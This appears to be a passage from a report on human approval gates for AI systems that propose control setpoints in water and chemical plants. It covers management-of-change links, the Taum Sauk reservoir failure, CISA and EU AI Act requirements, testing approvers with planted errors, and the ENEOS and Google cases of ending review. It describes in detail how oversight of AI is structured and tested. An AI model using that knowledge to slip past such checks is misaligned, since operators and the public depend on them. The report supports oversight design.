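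| Open record | What the screen should say | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Work order: half of contact tank isolated until Friday | "250 m³ in service, not 500. Result at 0.8 mg/L: 24. Required: 30." | Blocks the change |
| Temporary change: flow meter replaced by a fixed value of 250 | "Flow is not a live reading. Temporary value expires at 18:00." | Refers it to the process engineer |
| Disabled alarm: low chlorine, off since 03:00 | "No alarm will sound if dosing fails." | Holds the change until the alarm is back |
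| Approved MOC: minimum setpoint becomes 1.0 mg/L on 1 December | "0.8 mg/L will be outside the limit from 1 December." | Requires an earlier expiry date |

The record of the tank repair would expose the chlorine error, but it may be outside the management of change (MOC) system. Many plants would handle a tank repair as maintenance, with a work order and an isolation permit, because the crew returns the tank to its original state. A gate connected only to the MOC database could therefore miss the repair, so the software also needs to search maintenance records, isolation permits and the list of disabled alarms.

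#### Classifying the proposal

The software first checks whether the proposal needs a full management of change (MOC) review. It can look up the setting's address in a list prepared by engineers, as suggested earlier for deciding which changes need human approval. It should also check the setting's cross-references, because changing a setpoint may also change an alarm limit. If the proposal changes program logic or goes outside a reviewed limit, the control system should block the write unless there is an approved MOC, even if the approver accepts the change.

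#### Finding the right records

Next, the software looks up open records on every piece of equipment the proposal depends on. The setpoint may be listed as "AIC-204" in the control system and the tank as "contact tank, east half" in the work order, so somebody has to record that AIC-204 depends on the tank, its isolation valves, the flow meter, the dosing pump and the chlorine analyser. Recording these dependencies is probably the most laborious part of linking approvals to management of change. The list of assumptions behind each type of proposal is a good place to start, because every assumption concerns some equipment.

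A search by equipment will also return records that have no bearing on disinfection, such as an order to paint the tank's handrail. If the maintenance system has a field that marks orders for equipment out of service, the software can show those orders first and collapse the rest into a count.

Plants usually separate the office network, where maintenance records sit, from the control network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, favors designs in which AI doesn't need permanent access into the control network. One solution is for an intermediate server to copy the open records to the gate at fixed intervals. If it does this every four hours, a repair could be nearly four hours old before it appears. The screen should show the time of the last copy, and the approver may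 still need to phone about anything more recent.

#### Blocking or escalating

If a record changes an input and the recalculated result fails, as it does with half the tank isolated, the software can block the proposal without asking anyone. If the record's effect is unclear, the software should hold the proposal and name the person who can explain it. A message such as "Valve V-12 under repair, contact J. Ortiz, maintenance" is more useful than a red warning triangle.

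Outdated records can undermine this. Suppose the AI system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong. Open records conflict with 6 of the wrong proposals, but also with 40 sound ones because crews sometimes forget to close finished work orders.

share of conflicts that are real = 6 ÷ (6 + 40) ≈ 13%

If approvers see that seven in eight conflicts are false, they will soon start overriding them. Improving the records helps more than making the warning larger. If the maintenance supervisor confirms that a crew finished on Friday, the approver should be able to have the order closed straight away so that it doesn't block the next proposal.

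Missing records are harder to deal with, because a search that finds no open work order on the tank doesn't prove that the whole tank is in service. The screen should show "No open work orders found, valve positions not checked" rather than "No conflicts".

#### Writing the decision back

After the decision, the software should save the values, the assumptions and their sources, any conflicts it found, and who approved or refused the change. CISA recommends logging the AI system under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users. Otherwise, the log might list the 0.8 under the name of the operator whose account the AI system used.

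The saved assumptions are also useful after the approval. Suppose the works lowers chlorine to 0.8 mg/L in March, when the change is sound because the whole tank is in service. In June, a maintenance planner schedules a repair that will isolate half the tank. A gate that searches records only when the AI system makes a proposal would miss this conflict, because the repair was scheduled after the approval. If the link also checks new work orders against the saved assumptions, the planner sees "Raise chlorine to at least 1.0 mg/L first" before releasing the work order.

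#### Letting temporary changes expire

The OSHA rule requires plants to address the necessary time period for a change, but they often leave it out. According to ISHN's *Managing process changes*, a trade article that promotes MOC software, OSHA lists failure to document time limits for temporary changes among common areas of non-compliance. A temporary setpoint with no end date can easily become permanent, because the next shift has no reason to question it.

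For a temporary change, the gate can require an expiry date and remind the operator beforehand. When the time is up, the software can prepare the return to the old setting as a new proposal and check it against the records open at that moment. It shouldn't restore the old value automatically, since that value may have become unsafe in the meantime. If the approver extends the change, they should have to give a reason, and a second or third extension should go to an engineer.

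### When the AI system fills in the form

There is also a good case for letting an AI system draft the MOC paperwork. Filling in forms takes time, and busy people are tempted to avoid them by calling a change routine. An AI system could search hundreds of operating procedures for every mention of 1.2 mg/L, which a person might do badly or not at all.

An MOC form filled in by the AI system can repeat the mistake in the proposal. For the chlorine change, the system might enter "60 minutes' contact time, requirement met" under technical basis, "no adverse effect" under safety, and "no change" under procedures. All three answers depend on the stored figure of 500 m³, so checking the form against the proposal would not reveal the error. The form can also make the error harder to notice, because people expect an MOC form to reflect a review that has already happened.

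It is safer to limit which parts of the form the AI system fills in. It can enter the setting, the old and new values, and the procedures that mention them. Other software can enter the tank volume directly from the valve positions or work orders, with the source and time. The person responsible for the tank should write the safety condition before seeing the AI system's version. If the two versions disagree, the form should show both.

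A second signature on an AI-drafted form adds little if both signers read the same draft. Three people approved the Citibank payment, for example, because they all held the same mistaken belief.

### Small changes that add up

An MOC procedure that assesses each change separately can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the works requires a review only for a change that cuts the disinfection result by more than 20%. Over a year it makes three smaller cuts, with the baffling factor at 0.5 throughout. None of them requires a review, even if together they cut the result by more than 20%.

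| Change | Result with whole tank | Cut from previous result | Result with half the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full review | 72 mg·min/L | | 36 |
| Chlorine lowered from 1.2 to 1.0 mg/L | 60 | 17% | 30 |
| Flow raised from 250 to 300 m³ per hour | 50 | 17% | 25 |
| Water level lowered, leaving 450 m³ | 45 | 10% | 22.5 |

None of the changes reaches the 20% threshold, and the water still meets the requirement of 30 with the whole tank in service. But the works can no longer isolate half the tank safely. Nobody decided to give up that option, and the next repair crew will follow a procedure that was safe a year ago but no longer is.

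The software can catch this by comparing each proposal with the last fully reviewed state instead of the current one. Measured that way, the second change is a cut of 31%, from 72 to 50, so it would trigger a review. The baseline should change only after a full review, because otherwise each small approval would reset it.

The plant also needs to keep the old records. In a letter about how long to keep MOC documents, OSHA (2006) notes that safe operation depends partly on a process's original design. Without the record of the last full review, an engineer could not tell that 45 had once been 72.

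### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The 2005 failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, which did not involve AI, shows how changes to control settings can disable a safeguard. Taum Sauk's pumped-storage power station pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity demand is low and releases it through turbines when demand is high. The upper reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps in time.

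In autumn 2004, the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced its level instruments. Pressure sensors now measured the water level and stopped the last pump when it reached 1,596 feet above sea level. There were two backup probes, at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet. If the sensors failed, either probe was supposed to stop the pumps when water touched it. A survey put the lowest point of the wall at 1,596.99 feet.

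The *Event Chronology* compiled by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams, records what happened to the settings over the following year.

| Date | What changed | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | The probes acted only after a one-minute delay | To prevent intermittent shutdowns |
| December 2004 | A new drawing put the probes at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet | None that anyone could recall |
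| 15 February 2005 | Both probes had to be wet, where one had been enough | Consistency with the low-level probes |
| 27 September 2005 | Staff dropped one sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading | The reading was lower than the level they saw at the wall |
| 7 October 2005 | The last pump stopped at 1,594 feet instead of 1,596 | The pipe holding the sensors had come loose |

Several of these changes had a sensible purpose, such as keeping the pumps from stopping whenever a wave touched a probe. Lowering the pump limit was a cautious response to a bad sensor. But when somebody measured the probes on 30 September, they were at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet. The upper probe was now higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the reservoir could overflow before both probes were wet.

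When an operator stopped the last pump on 14 December 2005, the reservoir's sensors read 1,593.7 feet, but the true level was about 4 feet higher and water was already running over the wall. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, the report of an independent panel appointed by FERC, found that the embankment gave way and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water escaped, destroying a house and injuring the five people who lived there, three of them children.

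The missing fact was the height of the wall. AmerenUE had surveyed it in November 2004, but according to Hendron and colleagues, it apparently didn't occur to those setting the upper probe that 33 wall panels were lower than the probe. A screen displaying "safe only if both probes are below 1,596.99 feet" would have given a reviewer a condition to check.

Checking the records would not have been enough, though. The drawing gave the upper probe's height as 1,596.9 feet, about an inch below the lowest panel, so an automatic comparison would have passed it. The probe was about 9 inches higher than the drawing showed. Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness to explain when or why anyone had raised the probes that far. For a safeguard like this, the approver needs a recent measurement from the site as well as the record.

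The new instruments also had an effect that no change diff would show. AmerenUE believes the old level gauge had sunk by about a foot along with the wall. If so, the water was actually at about 1,595 feet when the gauge read 1,596. Installing accurate instruments and keeping the limit at 1,596 therefore let the water rise about a foot higher.

The October change shows why a temporary setting needs an expiry date. Stopping the pump at 1,594 feet allowed for a 3-foot sensor error before water reached the lowest part of the wall. By 23 November, AmerenUE had the materials to fix the pipe, but a diver might not have been available until the new year. Meanwhile, the error grew to about 4 feet. A weekly expiry would at least have prompted somebody to ask whether 3 feet was still enough and to check the level by eye.

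FERC's enforcement staff alleged that AmerenUE had raised the probes, added the delay and changed the logic without the approval its licence required. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006), the company agreed to pay $15 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It also agreed to appoint a chief dam safety engineer, who must approve every change to a dam's control system before it takes effect.

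That is an approval gate, and it would have let one person see all the changes together. Hendron and colleagues also blame the loose sensors, the narrow margin below the top of the wall, the lack of visual checks and the missing spillway. They conclude that a spillway large enough for both pumps would have prevented the failure even with every setting wrong.

### What authorities expect

#### The CISA guidance

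The CISA guidance of December 2025, issued by nine agencies in seven countries, is voluntary. For AI systems that only make recommendations, it suggests putting those recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. It urges more caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates control logic, the guidance calls for points at which a person can intervene, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a different sensor.

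CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It recommends training staff to check an AI system's output by other means, including their own senses. At the water works, staff could walk to the isolation valves to check.

CISA's advice on change management is more practical if a plant applies it to the AI system's permissions rather than to each proposal. The plant would do one management of change (MOC) review covering which settings the system may propose to change, within what limits and under what conditions. Proposals within those limits would then go to the approval gate, and anything outside them would get its own MOC. Applying the advice literally to every proposal could overwhelm a plant. If the system makes 60 setpoint proposals in a shift, nobody can give each one a full MOC review, and operators don't need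 one for their own routine adjustments. CISA doesn't specify what the change management process should show the approver, so a plant could follow the advice by adding only a box for an MOC number.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate start on 2 August 2028.

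It is debatable whether an AI system that proposes chlorine setpoints counts as a safety component. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes a component whose failure endangers people's health, which seems to cover such a system. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A supplier could argue that its product only saves chemicals. Chemical plants aren't on this list, although some of their equipment may fall under the product rules.

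Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't impose dual approval on a water works.

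An approval screen with a clear "reject" button would satisfy part of Article 14, because the operator could disregard the proposal. But the operator probably couldn't interpret "0.8 mg/L, requirement met" correctly without seeing the tank volume assumed in the calculation. The article doesn't mention maintenance records, but effective oversight of this proposal depends on them.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for the chlorine change. If a crew isolates half the tank two years after an approver accepted 0.8 mg/L, the planner will still need the condition attached to that approval, so the works should keep a record of the condition for as long as the setpoint remains in use.

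## How can a plant test whether its gate works?

To find out whether its gate would stop a wrong proposal, a plant has to give approvers some proposals that it already knows are wrong. The easiest figures to report from saved approval decisions are the share of proposals approved and the time each decision took, but neither shows whether approvers would catch a wrong proposal.

### Why the usual figures mislead

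A gate that approves 980 of 1,000 proposals could be in any of these situations:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI system, careful approver | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Good AI system, approver who rejects at random | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Poor AI system, inattentive approver | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI-written software, suggests comparing how often people override the machine with its measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its work. This comparison would identify someone who approves everything, but not the approver in the second row, who rejects 2% of proposals when 2% are wrong.

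Decision times are just as ambiguous. An operator who approves the chlorine proposal in six seconds may not have read it, or may already have known the tank's condition from walking past it ten minutes earlier. An operator who takes six minutes may have called the maintenance supervisor or may just have been on a break.

A plant can also look for mistakes after approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people found each defect during review, after it or in production. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the decisions in which the person agreed with the machine. Both are worth doing, but nothing in the plant's readings would reveal the chlorine mistake, and a sample audit can easily miss rare errors. The strict approver in the earlier example approved about 940 proposals, 2 of them wrong. An auditor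 who examined 100 of those would have only a one-in-five chance of finding either mistake.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently, and calls for explicit tests of that capacity. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers test it by deliberately inserting flawed proposals and measuring the share that people override. Developers have tested their automatic monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people behind those monitors. There also seems to be no published test of approvers in industrial plants.

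### Planting known errors on a simulator

The safest place for such a test is a training simulator fitted with the plant's real approval screen. Approvers work through a long series of proposals, mostly sound, with a few known errors among them. The errors should be of several types, such as these:

| Type of error | Test proposal | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plant state | Lower chlorine to 0.8 mg/L with half the tank isolated | Work order, valve positions or a phone call |
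| Stale data | Raise steam flow by 5 units because the vessel is at 80 °C, a reading that froze an hour ago (it is now at 88 °C) | The reading's age, or a second thermometer |
| Wrong unit | Set a high-level alarm to 6.5, a figure in feet, in a field that takes metres | The tank is only 3 metres deep |
| Hidden interaction | Raise water flow to 420 m³ per hour, the day after somebody approved 0.8 mg/L | Calculating both changes together |
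| Right value, wrong time | Raise steam flow by 5 units just before the cold feed slows for the night | The production schedule |

The approver must be able to find the fact that determines the right decision, or the test only measures guessing. In some cases, that fact should be missing from the computer records and available by phone from an instructor playing the maintenance supervisor, to test whether approvers call to check.

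The test should pair each wrong proposal with a sound one that looks the same at first glance. In the chlorine case, the sound proposal is the same cut from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L, but with the whole tank in service. An approver who rejects both may simply dislike low chlorine, and one who approves both hasn't taken the state of the tank into account. The test should also include sound proposals that look alarming, such as raising chlorine to 1.6 mg/L when high flow requires it.

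The software records each decision, the reason for any rejection, and the evidence the approver opened. The plant can calculate the unsafe and legitimate approval rates from the decisions. The reasons show which rejections were right only by luck. For example, someone who rejects the chlorine proposal because "0.8 looks low" stops this error but would miss it at 0.95. The evidence log shows whether the approver opened the work orders, which helps the plant choose a remedy.

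The test should count what approvers do, because noticing an error doesn't always change a decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

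### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose approvers catch all 30 planted errors. That sounds like a perfect gate, but it could be luck. If their true unsafe approval rate is p, the chance that they catch all n errors is:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 10%, the chance of catching all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. By convention, the upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. That is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of test cases.

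| Planted errors | 95% upper limit if approvers catch all | 95% upper limit if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

To show that its gate misses fewer than 1% of errors, a plant therefore needs to test it with about 300 errors and catch them all. To allow for one miss, it needs about 470.

A small test is much better at exposing a bad gate than at confirming a good one. Approvers who miss 20% of wrong proposals would miss about 6 of 30 and would have roughly a one in 800 chance of catching all 30, so 30 wrong proposals are a sensible start. To compare two approval screens, a plant needs around 200 wrong proposals for each screen to have a good chance of telling a 20% miss rate from a 10% one.

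Planted errors should be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. This makes the test long, since operators spend most of their time reviewing sound proposals. The next table assumes five minutes for each proposal.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Working time for 30 errors | Working time for 300 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 3% | 83 hours | 833 hours |
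| 10% | 25 hours | 250 hours |

If 25 approvers split the 83 hours, each spends a little over three hours, which could fit into a training day. Few plants could spare 2,500 hours. A plant that raises the share to 10% to save time should expect its approvers to do better in the test than on shift.

Several sites can pool their results. If ten waterworks each test their gate with 30 planted errors and catch them all, the average unsafe approval rate across the ten is probably below 1%. But each site still has only 30 results of its own, and a site with a 10% unsafe approval rate would catch all 30 errors about once in 25 tries. Pooling also makes sense only if the sites use the same screen and AI system and have similar access to plant records. Sharing the test proposals is useful even when these conditions don't hold, because engineers at ten sites will think of more kinds of error than engineers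 at one.

The variety of test errors matters as much as their number. Three hundred versions of the isolated tank error would show only that approvers look for isolated tanks. In the earlier example, approvers missed 20% of all errors but only 5% of the easy ones, so a test made up of easy errors would understate the overall miss rate. Nobody knows what mix of errors an AI system will make next year, so a plant should report results for each type of error instead of a single score. Errors that approvers have caught in real proposals are a good source of new test items.

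### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports already test people this way on a large scale. While security officers inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into a small share of the images. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted one. This also gives officers practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Approvers in plants seldom get such practice or feedback.

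In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to plant a threat image in 2.9% of bags. To check whether officers' scores were meaningful, the researchers compared them with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in these tests.

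But officers caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. This may be partly because some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Test proposals in a control room could also have telltale signs, such as a work order number out of sequence.

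Operators may also learn to recognise the test items. The officers' detection rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. A plant would have far fewer test items than the airport, which had a thousand or so images in each set, and operators talk to each other, so the plant would need to replace the items often.

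The airport's records also have no usable figure for false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of real bags rejected, and officers reject many of those for other reasons, such as too much liquid. An officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect detection rate. In a plant's test, a reviewer who rejected every change would also reject the sound twins, and those rejections would count as false alarms.

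Scoring individuals takes many images. Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 per officer, depending on the half-year, before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers rather than chance. They recommend at least 80% if the result has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images. If a plant inserted errors at the airport's rate, an approver who handles 60 proposals a shift would need nearly 60 shifts to see 100 planted errors. Most plants can therefore test the gate as a whole but can't fairly rank individual approvers.

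The time of the test matters too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. A test held on a quiet morning will probably overstate how well the gate works at the end of a night shift.

### Test proposals on a live system

Planting test proposals in a live control system is riskier than planting test images in baggage X-ray screening, because a planted chlorine proposal could change a town's water if an approver accepted it and the software failed to block it. The one advantage of live tests is that approvers can't tell when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. For most plants, that advantage doesn't justify the risk, at least until they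 have used a simulator to find out what their approvers miss.

A plant that tests its gate live needs to ensure that no test proposal can reach a controller. The gate can send approved test items to a dummy address, and a second program next to the controller can refuse anything on the test list. Engineers should first try this setup on an emulator by approving every test item.

The test must never introduce false information about the plant. A fake work order for the tank could lead an operator to raise the chlorine or a crew to open a valve. It is safer to submit a false proposal about a real situation. For example, when a crew has actually isolated half the tank, the test can propose 0.8 mg/L of chlorine.

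The software should not send test items during alarms or start-ups, or while a real proposal is waiting, and the shift manager should be able to cancel them. The Hawaii missile alert shows the danger of unannounced drills, so approvers should know that the plant runs such tests, as the airport officers did. They should also learn straight after each decision whether the proposal was a test. But a proposal can be unsound even if it was not a test. Buser and colleagues mention a similar danger at airports, where officers may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the software reports that it planted nothing there.

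The test tool is also a security risk, because it exists to put wrong proposals in front of approvers. Only a few people should have access to it, and their accounts should not be able to approve changes.

### Ending the review at ENEOS Materials

Some plants start by having a person approve every recommendation and later let the AI system act alone. The best-documented case is an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, although nearly all the accounts come from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI system, or from coverage Yokogawa sponsored.

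According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at the ENEOS plant used to adjust two valves on a distillation tower about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's system first learned the task by trial and error on a simulator, and engineers checked its behaviour against plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and, when they accepted them, typed them into the control system.

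The system then controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, after what Yokogawa (2023) describes as almost a year of field testing. Control Global reports that the system has now run for more than four years and used about 40% less steam than manual control over the first year.

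The reasons for ending the review are less clear. Before the system took direct control, the team asked whether control was stable, how the system responded to past problems, whether the product was within specification, and whether "veteran operators" were "satisfied" with the system's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). These are sensible questions, but Yokogawa gives no pass mark for any of them. The published accounts don't give the number of recommendations that operators rejected, or their reasons. At one decision every 15 minutes, six months would have produced about 17,500 decisions, and a tally of the rejections would have been far more informative than the operators' satisfaction.

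For the next stage, the system had to run the column alone for at least 30 days shortly before a scheduled shutdown, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa executive. This tested how well the AI system controlled the column, not whether operators could catch its errors.

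In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI system, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The column kept making good product, so they probably didn't need to stop it. But six months of review evidently hadn't prepared them for everything the system would do.

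ENEOS had better reasons to end the review than its operators' approval. Fixed limits, alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, operators could switch back to ordinary control, and a wrong valve movement would appear on the instruments as a change in level. The same approach could suit the steam vessel, but not the chlorine setpoint unless the works measured the tank volume in service.

### Google's data centres

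Google made a similar change in 2018, when it gave an AI system direct control of cooling at several data centres. Previously, managers decided whether to follow each of the system's recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that the system had cut the energy used for cooling at one data centre by 40%, in a live test with its recommendations switched on and off.

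Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out and supervise. That is a good reason to automate, but it isn't evidence that the recommendations were safe. When Google removed the review, it restricted the system to a narrower operating range, which reduced the energy savings, and had the local control system check every action against its own limits. Operators could also take back control at any time.

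*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on a later project whose evidence did not depend on anyone's approval. An AI system and the existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each of two sites. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

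This is strong evidence about energy but weak evidence about rare mistakes. Alternating days for three months gives about 45 days of AI control. Even if no serious error happened on those days, the true rate could still be as high as one bad day in 15 under the 3 ÷ n rule.

Luo and colleagues also give a good argument for a period of human review. Building managers could easily recognise a situation that broke one of their rules, but they found it very hard to list all the rules in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the AI system's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. An operator's rejection can reveal a rule that nobody had written down, provided the software prompts the operator for a reason and an engineer reads it.

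### What a run of approvals shows

Suppose operators approve 1,000 recommendations in a row. By the 3 ÷ n rule, they would reject at most about 0.3% of such recommendations in the long run. What this says about the AI system depends on how many wrong proposals the operators catch, which only planted errors can measure:

highest plausible share of wrong proposals = 0.3% ÷ share of wrong proposals caught

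| Share of wrong proposals that operators catch | Highest plausible share of wrong proposals |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 15% |

If the operators would not catch any errors, the 1,000 approvals show only that nobody objected. Even the 0.4% is probably optimistic, because the airport results suggest that real errors are harder to catch than planted ones.

A plant can interpret rejections in the same way. If operators correctly reject 4 of the 1,000 proposals and catch 80% of errors, the AI system probably made about 5 errors, and about one got through. If they catch only 20%, it probably made about 20, and about 16 got through.

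A plant should therefore set the criteria for ending the review before it starts: how well approvers must do on each type of planted error, how many real proposals they must judge, and which plant conditions the period must cover. Otherwise the review is likely to end when operators get tired of it. The conditions matter because equipment and instruments change. Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensor readings drift and then jump when somebody recalibrated the sensors. At the water works, a thousand sound proposals made with the whole tank in service are no evidence of what the AI system will propose during a repair. The review there should last at least until approvers have judged its proposals during one.
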